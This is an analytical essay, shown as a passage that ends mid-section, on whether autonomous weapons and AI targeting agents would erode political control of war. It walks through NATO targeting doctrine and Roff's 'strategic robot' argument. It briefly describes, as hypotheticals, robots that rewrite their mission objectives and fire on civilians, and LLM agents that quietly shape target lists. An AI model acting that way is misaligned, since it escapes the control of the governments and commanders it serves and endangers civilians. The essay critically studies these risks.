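# Would autonomous targeting remove political oversight of war and make targeting a strategic decision?

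## What political control of targeting means, and what an autonomous weapon is

Targeting is deciding what to attack in a war, and with what. In most modern armed forces, it starts with a government deciding what it wants from the war, continues through commanders and their staffs, and ends with a crew or a soldier firing at a particular target. For more than a decade, governments, lawyers and campaigners have argued over weapons that pick their own targets, and much of the argument has been about whether a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian. Heather Roff, then at the University of Denver, raised a different worry in *The Strategic Robot Problem* (2014). She argued that drawing up target lists is "inherently strategic" work, and that a military that hands it to a machine undermines its own system of command.

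Judging that worry takes some vocabulary from the theory of war and some from the debate on weapons.

### War and policy

Military writers divide war into three levels. The strategic level concerns the aims of the state, the operational level concerns campaigns, and the tactical level concerns individual fights. According to *The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020), an infographic from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), strategic command turns the political aim into military objectives, operational command turns those objectives into tasks for particular forces, and tactical command directs the units and weapons that carry out the tasks. For example, a government that wants an invader off its territory might set the objective of cutting the invading army's supplies. A campaign staff would turn that into the task of closing two railway lines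 within a fortnight, and a squadron would bomb a bridge to help carry it out.

The reasoning behind this arrangement comes mostly from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian officer whose *On War* was published in 1832, after his death. Clausewitz saw war as a continuation of policy, so he thought policy had to govern how armies fight. He distinguished only two levels of war, tactics and strategy, and *Political Control over the Use of Force* (Nielsen, 2001) shows how much depends on his definitions of them. The goal of tactics is victory. Strategy is "the use of the engagement for the purpose of the war", and that purpose is the peace the government wants, which may or may not require beating the enemy outright. Nielsen adds that Clausewitz defended political control because he thought it was how states succeed in war, not as a matter of values.

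Others have disagreed. In Nielsen's reading, Sun Tzu left the general free to act once the ruler had chosen war. After President Truman dismissed him, General Douglas MacArthur told the US Congress that "war's very object is victory". If MacArthur was right, a good tactical result is good whether or not it serves a political aim.

An invented case shows why it may not be. Suppose the government fighting the invader also wants a powerful neighbour to stay out of the war. One of its pilots finds an enemy air-defence radar and destroys it with a single missile. The strike succeeds tactically, but it kills a dozen technicians from the neighbouring country who were running the radar, and the neighbour joins the war. The government is now worse off than if the pilot had missed. Nothing in the cockpit could have warned her, because the fact that mattered was diplomatic, and if anybody knew it, they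 were probably in the capital.

### What political control consists of

Political control of targeting, or political oversight, is a government's ability to decide what its forces may attack, for what purpose and within what limits, and to change or stop an attack. A machine could take over one part of this control without affecting the others.

1. *Setting aims.* The government decides what the war is for.
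2. *Approving classes of target.* It decides that its forces may attack air defences, say, but not power stations. A broad class of this kind is a target set.
3. *Approving individual targets.* Somebody with the authority to do so approves this radar, at this site. Leaders sometimes keep that authority for themselves and more often delegate it to commanders.
4. *Imposing limits.* The government may forbid strikes near a border, or strikes likely to kill more than a certain number of civilians.
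5. *Stopping.* The government can call off an attack or suspend a campaign, and its forces obey soon enough for the order to matter.

Governments routinely delegate most of the third component. No cabinet approves every tank as a target, and a government that leaves those decisions to its brigade commanders still controls the war as long as it keeps the rest. In the radar case, control failed over either the individual target or the limits. Either someone who knew about the technicians should have reviewed the site, or a standing rule should have barred pilots from attacking radars that the neighbour was helping to run.

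UNIDIR compares the whole process to an iceberg, with the weapon as the visible part and the critical decisions, made well before anyone deploys it, underneath. If most of the control lies in those earlier decisions, a machine that acts only when the weapon is used removes fairly little of it, while a machine involved in the earlier decisions could remove a great deal.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

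An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages (applies force to) targets without further action by an operator. This is very nearly the Pentagon's definition, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes in full. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) applies much the same test in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The American definition expressly includes weapons whose operators watch them and can override them, so a supervised weapon is still autonomous if it can fire without further human action.

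Existing weapons "select" targets by a process much cruder than deliberation. People describe in advance a pattern of sensor readings, called the target profile, and the weapon applies force when its readings match. Richard Moyes developed the idea in *Target profiles* (2019), a paper for Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons. In his terms, an artillery crew applies force to a "where and when", because somebody has judged that the enemy is at those coordinates now, while a weapon with a target profile applies force to a "what", wherever and whenever it appears. The simplest case is the landmine. A common profile for an anti-personnel mine is anything that presses on it with a weight of more than 10 kilograms. The profile is intended for soldiers, but a child or a goat can also match it.

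More elaborate weapons work on the same principle. Many navies defend their ships with close-in weapon systems, which are fast-firing guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Their target profile can be as simple as an object's speed and heading. Large raids would overwhelm a crew that had to approve each shot, so the crew switches on an automatic mode and watches, ready to intervene. Anti-radiation missiles home in on the radio emissions of radars. Loitering munitions fly over an area and search it until something matches their profile. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, is a loitering munition that searches for a transmitting radar and destroys it. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, points out that the usual definition covers all of these long-established weapons as well as the weapons of science fiction.

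A Harpy sent over the same ground as the pilot would have hit the same radar. Its target profile describes radar emissions, which don't reveal the technicians' nationality. A commander can compensate for this only before launch, by restricting the weapon's target types, search area and search time.

The US military has used all three restrictions, according to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS. It has also given up a weapon when the restrictions seemed too weak. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System could fly 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for missile launchers whose signatures matched those in its library. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially over larger areas and longer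 flights.

Current practice is still fairly cautious. The ICRC finds that militaries typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and nearly always with an operator watching. It also finds that militaries are becoming less cautious, using these weapons against more kinds of target and more often offensively. Russia's V2U, a loitering munition that appeared in February 2025, can reportedly find and attack targets with no link to an operator.

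Moyes also considered a weapon that constructs its own profile. This would be a much bigger change than better sensors. With a fixed profile, people choose the class of target before launch, so they keep the second component of political control. A weapon that constructed its own profile would take over that component as well, which makes it much closer to the machine that worried Roff.

### Neighbouring systems

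A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a person on the ground decides whom or what to attack and when to fire.

The Pentagon also defines semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. CNAS explains that a person chooses the target before activating a semi-autonomous weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon finds its target after a person activates it.

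The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is blurry in practice. The CBU-105, an American bomb, releases 40 small submunitions over a group of vehicles, and each can find an armoured vehicle on its own. The Pentagon treats such weapons as semi-autonomous because a person chose the group, but it is unclear how tight a group has to be. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026 during a White House-ordered review of those definitions, gives a hypothetical example in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation. Aerial reconnaissance found the tanks 20 minutes before the launch, but they have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The Pentagon's wording does not settle whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one.

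The same article describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole attack by itself but reportedly waits for an operator's approval. Whether it counts as an autonomous weapon therefore depends on a policy about its use, which a government can change much faster than it can build a weapon.

Of the systems related to autonomous weapons, decision-support systems matter most for political control. These programs find, rank or recommend targets for people to decide on, but do not attack. The ICRC leaves them out of its definition of autonomous weapons. Guyot and Moyes (2026), in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, treat them as a separate danger and want states to stop basing target recommendations on them until there are rules. Software that drafts a target list acts in the middle of the targeting process, where staffs turn objectives into particular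 things to hit, whereas a ship's defensive gun acts at the end, on a class of target that people have already approved. Roff's argument is about making target lists, so it could also apply to a program that never fires, if officers approve whatever it produces.

### Two ways of moving targeting to the strategic level

The claim that autonomy will move targeting "to the strategic level" is ambiguous. Roff uses it to mean that a machine takes over strategic judgements, such as which attacks would serve the purpose of the war. This meaning has nothing to do with rank, since the machine could be in a headquarters or in a munition.

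It can also mean that a president or a minister makes decisions that a colonel or a ship's captain used to make. Leaders did this long before computers. Nielsen's examples include Lincoln in the American Civil War, Hitler, and Kennedy, who was deeply involved in the operational details of the naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962. The head of the US Navy regarded the defence secretary's repeated requests for those details as interference and resisted them.

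A machine that took over strategic judgement would weaken political control. Leaders who took decisions away from subordinates would strengthen it, at least formally, though Hitler's example suggests they would not necessarily fight the war any better. The same software might conceivably have either effect, depending on who uses it. We cannot use evidence about one effect to predict the other, so we cannot infer from Kennedy's conduct in 1962 what happens when nobody senior is choosing.

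### Three claims

The case against autonomous targeting, in its full form, combines three claims:

1. Targeting is inherently strategic.
2. Delegating targeting to a machine removes political oversight.
3. The result could be unintended escalation, meaning a rise in the scale or scope of a conflict that no responsible leader chose.

Roff makes the claims about strategy and command in the summary of her argument. The ICRC and others name escalation as a danger of autonomous weapons. Each of these claims could be true without the others, although presenting them in this order makes them look as if each leads to the next.

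Even if targeting is entirely strategic, political oversight might survive, because governments often delegate strategic judgements to generals. MacArthur had wide latitude in Korea, but Truman could still dismiss him. Calling a machine's targeting strategic does not settle whether a government could keep similar control over the machine.

Oversight could also disappear when nobody has delegated strategic decisions, such as what a war is for. An ordinary pressure mine, for example, will still explode under a 10-kilogram load after the government that laid it has signed a ceasefire, and the government cannot deactivate it remotely.

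Escalation can happen without a machine making strategic decisions or a loss of oversight. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. CNAS attributes this to the mental overload of the ship's commanders, who were dealing with threats from aircraft and gunboats at once. People made that decision, in a navy that answered to an elected government, and a similar mistake could widen a war. A loss of oversight also does not have to lead to escalation. If the off switch failed on a ship's defensive gun in the open ocean, nobody could control the gun, but it would most likely keep shooting only at incoming missiles.

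## How military doctrine separates tactical from strategic targeting

The claim that targeting is inherently strategic depends on the meaning of "strategic", which has shifted over a century of air warfare. Early writers on air power called a target strategic because of what it was. Under current doctrine, the official guidance that armed forces write for their own commanders and staffs, whether a target is strategic depends on what its loss would do, so the same target can be strategic in one war and trivial in the next.

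### From kinds of target to effects

Giulio Douhet, an Italian general, argued in *The Command of the Air* (1921) that bombers could win a war by attacking the cities and industry behind the front. In the 1930s, instructors at the US Air Corps Tactical School in Alabama developed a more selective version. They saw an industrial economy as a web and wanted to bomb the few parts on which everything else depended, such as electric power, railways and oil. Under either theory, it was easy to tell from a map of the enemy's country which targets were strategic, such as a refinery, and which were tactical, such as a tank.

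The Americans organised their air forces along the same lines in 1946, setting up a Strategic Air Command, which flew the long-range bombers, and a Tactical Air Command, which supported armies. The labels fitted badly in Vietnam, where for much of the war the "strategic" B-52s bombed jungle in the South while "tactical" fighter-bombers attacked bridges and fuel depots in the North.

Sorting targets by kind can also mislead planners about how much a strike will matter. Destroying a refinery, which is a strategic target by kind, will not stop an enemy's tanks this month if the enemy has stockpiled a year's supply of diesel. The air-defence radar in the earlier example was by kind about as tactical as a target can be, but its destruction brought another country into the war.

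Official wording gradually put more emphasis on effects. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF Intelligence Targeting Guide* (1998) already applied the same methods at the tactical, operational and strategic levels. In an early edition of NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting*, acting on a target "remains a tactical event", but the effect must be relevant to the commander's operational objectives. The 2016 edition treated "political guidance and oversight" as inherent in the targeting process.

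The American manuals make the point more strongly. The 2018 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60*, which covers all the US services, lists "effects-based" as one of its four principles and bases a target's importance on what it could contribute to the commander's objectives. The 2021 edition of the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* says that no target is important "merely because it exists", or even because it is a crucial part of a larger system. The instructors in Alabama, by contrast, taught a method based on finding the crucial parts of systems. The Air Force's separate doctrine on strategic attack also defines such attacks by their purpose, as offensive action chosen to achieve national strategic objectives.

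The Air Force illustrates the approach with an enemy that buys satellite images. Once fighting has started, American aircraft could bomb the ground stations that receive them. Before then, the government could try to deny the enemy the images without force, either by having diplomats persuade the seller's country to stop the sales or by buying the images itself at a higher price.

The Air Force warns that targeting separated from the commander's objectives becomes "an inputs-based exercise in target servicing", in which planners simply match available resources to available targets. Staffs can make this mistake without autonomous systems. A headquarters with spare aircraft and a database of known sites can order strikes for weeks without anyone asking whether they bring the war aim closer.

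The latest editions keep the same approach. NATO's dates from November 2021 and the American joint manual from September 2024. The U.S. Air Force's *Support to Unit Level Targeting* (2026) repeats the joint manual's definition of a target, which still depends on whether the thing performs a function for the enemy. The Air Force reissued its own manual on 1 May 2026. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026), the new edition includes 50 revised definitions from the joint manual, adds requirements on reducing civilian harm, and treats dynamic targeting as a process rather than a type of mission. None of the announced changes brings back the idea that some things are strategic by nature.

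### An oil refinery in NATO's targeting cycle

If a target's value depends on the effect of striking it, someone has to choose which effects to seek, and someone has to match them to particular buildings. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) divides this work among several levels of command, in enough detail to follow one target through the whole process.

Suppose NATO is fighting a state that has invaded one of its members. A refinery near the border with a neutral country makes diesel for the invading army and heating oil for a city of half a million people.

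NATO targeting starts with political direction from the North Atlantic Council, in which all the member governments sit. The Council sets the military objectives, the end state it wants and any restraints. Its guidance goes to the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), NATO's top operational commander, and to his headquarters, SHAPE. SHAPE drafts a list of target sets with the commander of the joint task force, the general or admiral who will run the campaign. The list then goes to the Military Committee, where senior officers represent the member states, and from there to the Council for approval. The Council can attach conditions, such as requiring that certain attacks come back to it for a decision. It also approves the rules of engagement, which govern when units may use force, and authorises a level of collateral damage for the operation.

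NATO offers 24 target sets as examples for a war against a state. They include the petroleum industry, air defence forces and electric power, but also religious leaders, neutral media and the general public. The last three appear because NATO counts as a target anything it might try to affect, including by persuasion. The United States has formally reserved the right to use its own narrower definition. When the North Atlantic Council approves the petroleum set, it lets staffs look for fuel targets, but it does not make any particular refinery lawful to bomb.

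The joint targeting cycle then runs through six phases.

Phase 1 sets the intent, objectives and guidance. The task force commander, at the operational level, turns the strategic plan into a campaign plan and selects the approved target sets that would serve it. If the objective is to halt the invader's armour within a month, fuel is an obvious candidate. The commander must state what the attacks should achieve, within what limits, and how the staff will measure success. A targeting annex to the operation plan records this and names the commanders who hold engagement authority, the right to order particular attacks. Political input is heaviest in this phase because everything in the annex has to fit the Council's guidance.

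In phase 2, target development, intelligence analysts study the enemy's fuel supply as a system and work out the refinery's role in it. They record the refinery's location, function and importance, and estimate how the enemy would cope without it, perhaps by importing diesel. Other intelligence staff, at least one level of command above the task force, coordinate a check on the quality of the evidence.

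A Target Validation Board then decides whether the refinery is a valid target. The task force commander chairs the board or delegates that role, and operations, intelligence and legal staff support it. The board checks the refinery against the commander's objectives, the law and the rules of engagement, and assesses the credibility of the sources. NATO calls the refinery a dual-use facility because it supplies both an army and a city. The lawyers must decide whether it is a military objective and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

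When there is doubt about whether a normally civilian object is helping the enemy's military action, NATO presumes that it is not. The United States rejects that presumption in a formal reservation, arguing that it may require more certainty than is possible in combat. Two allied legal advisers with the same information could therefore disagree about the refinery.

If the board validates the refinery, it goes on the joint target list and becomes eligible for attack, but nobody has ordered an attack yet. The Council takes no part in an ordinary validation, so political input in this phase comes mainly through its earlier guidance. Member governments also vet targets themselves.

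In phase 3, capabilities analysis, operational-level staff work out how to produce the effect. They might bomb the distillation units, cut the refinery's electricity or disrupt its control system with a cyber operation. They estimate the likely civilian casualties with an American method that NATO has adopted, and for an industrial site they must also consider toxic releases. They then produce a draft ranking of targets. Two political constraints apply in this phase. Member states keep their cyber weapons under national control, and if the estimated harm exceeds what the Council has delegated to the task force commander, the decision must go to a higher level.

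*Phase 4: decision and assignment.* The task force commander approves the joint prioritized target list, which is a formal order to attack the targets on it. Each component command, such as air or naval, receives its own prioritized list drawn from the joint one. Say the refinery goes to the air component. A member government can still veto its own country's participation through a representative at the headquarters. The attack can go ahead after a veto, but the air commander has to find another country's aircraft.

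In phase 5, planning and execution, the work moves to the tactical level. The air component issues a tasking order and a squadron plans the mission. According to the US Air Force, specialists at the unit check whether the assigned weapon suits the target. If they change the weapon, they must have the holder of engagement authority validate the change before the mission. The crew should cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the refinery is not a military objective or the harm to civilians would be excessive. Governments influence this phase mostly through rules they made weeks earlier, although the commander can redirect aircraft if priorities change.

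In phase 6, assessment, analysts establish the physical damage, then whether the refinery has stopped working, and then whether the army is short of fuel. NATO distinguishes "doing things right" from "doing the right things". A squadron can put every bomb on its aim point and still not be doing the right thing if the enemy has switched to imported diesel. The task force commander receives a recommendation to attack again, try something else or take the refinery off the target list. NATO's description of this phase assigns no decision to the Council, so commanders are the first to judge whether the attacks still serve the purpose governments approved them for.

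The refinery example partly supports Roff's claim that drawing up target lists is strategic work. Validation links each target to political aims by testing it against objectives that come ultimately from the Council. But the governments decided only that their forces could attack fuel, within certain limits. An operational-level commander decided to attack this refinery, and to do so before some other target. In NATO's terms the prioritized target list is an operational document, and its strategic content comes from decisions that other people made earlier.

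### Restricted, no-strike and sensitive targets

Two further lists, and a separate review, deal with targets that the ordinary route would handle badly.

The restricted target list contains valid targets that forces may attack only under certain conditions, or may not attack for now. The reason may be political, operational or environmental. For example, a task force commander might allow attacks on a refinery's power supply but not on its storage tanks, so that the city has heating oil for the winter. A restriction has to specify what it forbids, how long it lasts and who may lift it.

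The no-strike list contains things protected by international law or a policy decision, such as the hospital across the road from the refinery. A site can lose this protection. In NATO's example, an empty hospital that the enemy uses as a command post may become a target, but one that still treats patients stays protected. The United States objects to this wording because an enemy could shield a headquarters just by keeping a ward open. If the Council or SACEUR put the site on the list, the task force commander also needs approval to remove it.

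Politically sensitive targets get a separate review. NATO defines a sensitive target as one that needs review and approval by the alliance's strategic level, a member government, or both. For the Air Force, a target may be sensitive because attacking it would exceed national thresholds for harm to civilians and their surroundings, would exceed national rules of engagement, or could have "adverse political ramifications".

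Suppose a company from the neutral neighbour owns a third of the refinery. During planning, SACEUR's staff flag the refinery as sensitive, and after validation it goes on the restricted list. The task force commander can no longer approve the attack alone. The request to attack goes to SHAPE, where a Strategic Targeting Board examines it and a Target Clearance Board presents it to SACEUR. He can approve the attack, reject it or send it to the Council. Only the authority that imposed the restriction can remove it. Member governments can run separate reviews of targets they consider sensitive even if NATO doesn't, and NATO asks them to announce such targets early because the reviews take time.

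The same boards handle requests to attack anything outside the approved target sets. If the Council had left the petroleum industry off its list, the task force commander could not have added the refinery by arguing that circumstances had changed. The proposal would have had to go back up to the Council.

Sensitive-target review is the part of the system best suited to the earlier radar case, but it would have worked only if someone had connected the technicians with that radar. SACEUR identifies sensitive targets in advance "as far as possible", a reasonable standard that still misses targets nobody thought to consider sensitive.

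### When time is short

Most of this process takes days or weeks. Deliberate targeting is for targets that planners know about early enough to put through the full cycle. Some are scheduled for attack at a fixed time. Others are on call, meaning planners have prepared the attack but are waiting for the target to appear.

Dynamic targeting covers targets that planners found too late or did not expect, usually within the current 24-hour period. The Air Force cautions against assuming that deliberate targeting is for buildings and dynamic targeting is for vehicles. In one of its examples, a land commander wants a bridge destroyed at a particular hour to trap an enemy force. If the enemy arrives early, the same bridge must be attacked immediately.

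Suppose a drone sees twenty tanker trucks leave the refinery for the front. They will disperse within an hour. Staff at the air component go through a shorter sequence, which NATO calls find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. They establish exactly where the trucks are, keep sensors on them and watch for civilians nearby. In the "target" step, they check the rules of engagement and the collateral damage limits, and the person with engagement authority approves or refuses the attack. The last three steps are the attack, any follow-up opportunity it creates, and a judgement of the result.

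No board meets during that hour and no minister hears about the trucks, but the political checks still apply because the governments set them in advance. The trucks must belong to a target set the Council has approved, the expected harm must fall within the authorised level, and the no-strike list remains in force. For the most urgent category, which NATO calls time-sensitive targets, the task force commander also prepares a matrix showing who may approve what. If a new kind of urgent target falls outside the approved sets, the request must go through SACEUR to the Council, even if the target escapes in the meantime.

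NATO prints a sample matrix. Its entries show how engagement authority rises and falls with the type of target:

| Urgent target | Who may approve the attack | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Surface-to-air missile that threatens air operations | Component commander | Ahead of all planned targets |
| Loaded ballistic missile launcher | Task force commander | Ahead of all planned targets |
| Enemy political leader | SACEUR | As soon as possible without affecting priority targets |
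| Enemy military leader | Component commander | As soon as possible without affecting priority targets |

A component commander can approve an attack on an enemy general, but only SACEUR can approve one on an enemy president, even though both targets may be equally hard to find and quick to disappear. In this sample at least, who must approve an attack depends more on its likely political consequences than on the shortage of time. NATO generally advises delegating engagement authority to the lowest practical level, but accepts that political considerations may require a senior commander to keep it.

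People write a matrix of this kind, like the target profile of an autonomous weapon, before they know what will turn up. But an officer applies the matrix. If the trucks have the neutral country's number plates, she can stop and call someone, even though the matrix doesn't mention number plates.

NATO has a separate category, combat engagement, for fighting that is too fast for deliberate or dynamic targeting. Its targeting procedures do not apply to close combat or limit self-defence. A tank crew that meets an enemy tank at a crossroads, for example, does not consult a target list before firing. Governments control this kind of shooting through rules of engagement, law and training. It could make up much of the shooting in a large ground war.

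### Doctrine outside NATO

Much less is public about how other military powers make these decisions. Neither Russia nor China publishes a targeting manual comparable to NATO's, so outside analysts rely on military journals, textbooks such as the Chinese *Science of Military Strategy*, and what the two countries' forces do. Russian officers write about "critically important targets", and Chinese officers about attacking the systems that hold an enemy force together. Both ideas resemble the Western interest in effects. But it is unclear from these sources whether a commander could attack a refinery without asking, or who in Moscow or Beijing would have to approve it. The division of labour described here is therefore Western. It is also official doctrine, which a NATO or American headquarters may not follow closely under pressure.

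### Where tactical choice ends

Even within NATO, doctrine does not draw a clear line between tactical and strategic choices. The Air Force places targeting at all three levels of war and describes it as "inherently estimative and anticipatory". If the effect of an attack determines its level, then classifying an attack means predicting its effect. A staff officer who treats a strike as routine is predicting that it will have no wider consequences. If that prediction is wrong, a strategic strike has gone ahead without being seen by the people who should have reviewed it.

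NATO's definition of a sensitive target has a similar weakness. It defines a target as sensitive if it needs high-level review, so it doesn't help a captain decide whether a particular target needs that review. The targeting annex can list criteria that cover the cases planners foresaw, such as embassies, dams or foreign-owned refineries. For other targets, review depends on a junior person noticing that something is odd and having time to mention it.

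There are also choices within a single target. Suppose hitting the refinery's storage tanks would cause a three-week shortage, while hitting the distillation units would shut the plant for two years. Either strike would count as attacking the refinery and would satisfy the petroleum target set. The difference matters a great deal to a government that wants the neighbour's goodwill or expects to pay for reconstruction. But the choice arises during capabilities analysis, when specialists compare bombs and fuses, and under NATO's procedure the staff brief the commander on such options only "if required". Restrictions can settle the choice beforehand if someone has anticipated it.

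Approving targets one at a time creates another gap. Each attack on a refinery, rail yard or power station may be lawful, within its limits and useful to the campaign, but forty of them may amount to a war on the enemy's economy that the governments never discussed. Staff ought to notice this during the assessment phase, but they work for the commander who approved the target list.

The uncertainty is greatest when communications fail. In the foreword to its 2021 manual, the Air Force expects enemies to be able to disrupt its communications, and wants airmen at all levels to be comfortable making decisions based on the commander's intent when cut off from higher-level decision makers. This is sensible preparation for a war against a capable opponent, but it also moves targeting decisions down to the tactical level when a government cannot review them. A squadron out of contact for two days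 would still have its target list and limits, but it would not know that the neutral neighbour had sent engineers to the refinery that morning.

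## The case that a machine choosing targets would be making strategy

Under NATO and American doctrine, a target belongs on a list only if somebody has connected it to an objective. Roff based her argument on this step, which she thought the debate over autonomous weapons had neglected. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, also argues that any analysis of autonomous weapons should begin with the targeting process.

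The argument of *The Strategic Robot Problem* comes to five steps. Four are Roff's, and the third is a reconstruction that joins them up.

1. Militaries create objectives, and so identify possible targets, through an established process.
2. The ability to make target lists with that process is inherently strategic.
3. *Reconstruction:* a weapon that really chose its own targets would need this ability.
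4. Handing the ability to a machine undermines existing command and control structures and makes people redundant.
5. There are therefore prudential and moral reasons for caution in the race for more autonomy in war.

Without the third step, the argument would apply to software that makes target lists but not to weapons. Someone could accept all five steps and still want some autonomous weapons.

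### Given a target or given an aim

A weapon probably doesn't need to make lists in order to select targets, because weapons have selected targets without them for 80 years. In a later interview with the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, Roff traced the first autonomous weapon to 1944, when the Allies were shooting down German V-1 flying bombs. They combined radar, a computer that calculated where to fire, and shells with fuses that went off near the target. By her account, people switched on the equipment and loaded the shells, and the rest was automatic. Those guns were not making strategy, because people had already decided that V-1s were worth shooting down.

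This suggests a dilemma, which is also a reconstruction. If people give a machine its targets, either one by one or as a target profile, they have decided what is worth attacking, so the machine isn't choosing in the sense that matters here. If the machine works out for itself what is worth attacking, it must know what the attacks are for. That means interpreting the aims of the war, which is making strategy.

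A five-level scale in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a paper on cyber operations, helps to show what separates the two cases. It ranks instructions to an AI system by how much the person giving them has specified. For the refinery in the earlier NATO example, three of the levels might look like this:

- *Level 1:* hit these distillation units with this weapon at 3 a.m.
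- *Level 3:* put this refinery out of action, by whatever method works.
- *Level 5:* halt the enemy's armour within a month.

The machine chooses the targets as well as the method only at level 5. The same system can receive instructions at any of these levels, so the term "strategic robot" describes how a machine is used more than what kind of machine it is. A government could create one by changing the orders it gives to software it already owns.

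Heller (2023) argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that autonomous weapons do not "decide" at all, but execute targeting rules that people programmed into them, even when nobody foresaw the particular result. He is answering the moral objection that only a human should decide to kill, and his answer works well for the guns of 1944 but is less helpful at level 5. A general whose government has told him to halt the enemy's armour is also carrying out an instruction, but the government would still want to know how he had understood it.

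Militaries are now asking for machines that take broad instructions. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) points to the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which promised AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Days later the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to commercial technology firms, offered a $100 million prize for software that would let commanders direct autonomous vehicles by describing the effects they want in plain language. In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander tells an agent to "maintain air superiority over sector 7". The agent works out its own sub-goals, such as watching the area and arranging interceptions, and reorders them when a new radar track appears.

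That agent is interpreting an aim, but hardly a political one. Whoever ordered it to hold sector 7 had presumably already considered why the sector mattered and whose aircraft might be in it. Many cases between level 1 and level 5 are like this, so the dilemma is less clear-cut than it looks. If people tell a machine to attack any transmitting radar in a defined area of sea, it chooses among radars but has little to interpret. If they tell it to attack the petroleum industry, it has to choose between a refinery, a pipeline and a port, and the right choice depends on what the government wants the country to look like afterwards. Both instructions name a class of target, and the broader the class, the more political judgement people leave to the machine.

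### Is every target strategic?

The claim that targeting is "inherently strategic" is false if it means that every choice of target is a strategic decision. A tank crew that fires on an enemy tank is not making strategy. Much of the autonomy now going into weapons serves similarly limited needs. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes "last mile" systems, which take over near the end of an attack. Some improve targeting or extend an operator's reach, and others let a weapon finish its mission after jamming has cut the link to its operator. They do not search vast areas for targets.

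Roff's claim, however, is about the ability to make lists. Making a list requires judgements about what to put first and what to leave out, which can't be seen in any single entry. A staff could list radars, bridges and fuel depots, each an unremarkable target. If it ranked the depots first, it would commit the air force to a slow campaign against supplies instead of a quick one against the enemy's air defences. An ally that expected a short war might object. It is therefore reasonable to say that nobody can make a good target list without knowing what the war is for.

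Work can depend on strategic aims without being a strategic decision. A quartermaster who orders winter clothing has to know whether the government expects to be fighting in January, but is not making strategy. A NATO commander who ranks targets likewise works within guidance from governments and cannot change it. A machine in the same position would be making strategy only to the extent that the guidance left strategic questions open.

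### Does drawing up a list amount to deciding on it?

A machine could draft the target list and leave the approval to a commander. In *The Automation of Authority*, Phillips (2021) writes of the computer analysis behind drone strikes: "Analysis, however, is not decision-making." If the same is true of target lists, a program that drafts one does not decide what to attack.

A program that drafts a target list makes some of the decisions, just as a travel agent does by showing you only beach resorts. A commander can strike out a bad entry but cannot easily notice that a good one is missing. If the program never proposes fuel depots, they can be left off the list without anyone having rejected them.

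Davidovic goes much further, arguing that agents built on large language models take over both initiative and interpretation. Such an agent can decide which sensors to point where, which of two conflicting reports to believe, and when it has enough evidence to recommend a target. If a drone shows four vehicles and a patrol reports a "small convoy", the agent may conclude that the discrepancy is significant. An officer who then approves the target is judging a picture the agent assembled, so Davidovic thinks human judgement has little effect in that part of the process. She concludes that militaries cannot justifiably use some of these agents in lethal operations for the foreseeable future.

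Her argument rests on what such agents can do in principle, and she says it is unclear how far militaries have got with them. It would also imply that generals decide nothing, since they have always worked from pictures their staffs assembled, and nobody believes that. Whether a commander is really deciding should depend on whether he has time to question the draft, can find out what it left out, and sometimes sends it back, all of which vary between headquarters. An agent that only draws up a list can in effect decide on it if the commander does nothing more than approve it.

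### Would command suffer?

The law can hold commanders responsible for crimes by their forces only if they had some degree of knowledge and control. Roff (2011) had earlier argued, in *Command Responsibility and Lethal Autonomous Robots*, that commanders of machines that learn would have neither, so legal responsibility for war crimes would disappear from the battlefield. She imagined an American assault in 2034 in which several robots rewrite their mission objectives and fire on civilians and friendly troops. She also rejected holding commanders liable regardless of what they knew, because this would destroy the doctrine of command responsibility that it was meant to save.

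Heller thinks the gap in responsibility is tiny. He cites the appeal judgment in the case of Naser Orić, a Bosnian commander. The Yugoslavia tribunal held that prosecutors need not identify the individual perpetrators, as long as they show that the perpetrators belonged to a group under the commander's control. By that reasoning, a court could convict a superior even if the programmer or operator under them was never identified. In Heller's view, the law would fail only if the unidentified person was also outside any military or civilian chain of command.

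Heller may well be right about the law, but trials take place after the damage is done. Political control requires a commander who can roughly predict what a machine will do and redirect it during the war. Roff's doubts about control therefore still hold, even if she is wrong about responsibility.

The claim that people would become redundant is harder to defend. A machine that made target lists would replace the people who make them now, but the government would still have to set the aim of the war, impose limits and decide when to stop. In the interview with the Carnegie Council, Roff herself was confident that militaries would keep oversight of autonomous weapons, though perhaps at a distance from the battlefield or well before the attack. Her worry was narrower than redundancy and more convincing. She said the open questions were how much distance and time to allow, and what happens if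 the fight changes after somebody has launched a weapon they cannot recall.

### Why political aims are hard to write down

If choosing targets requires knowing what the war is for, a government could include its aim in the machine's instructions, but governments often do not have an aim that is precise enough. Language models can already work from a commander's intent written in ordinary prose, so comprehension is probably not the main obstacle.

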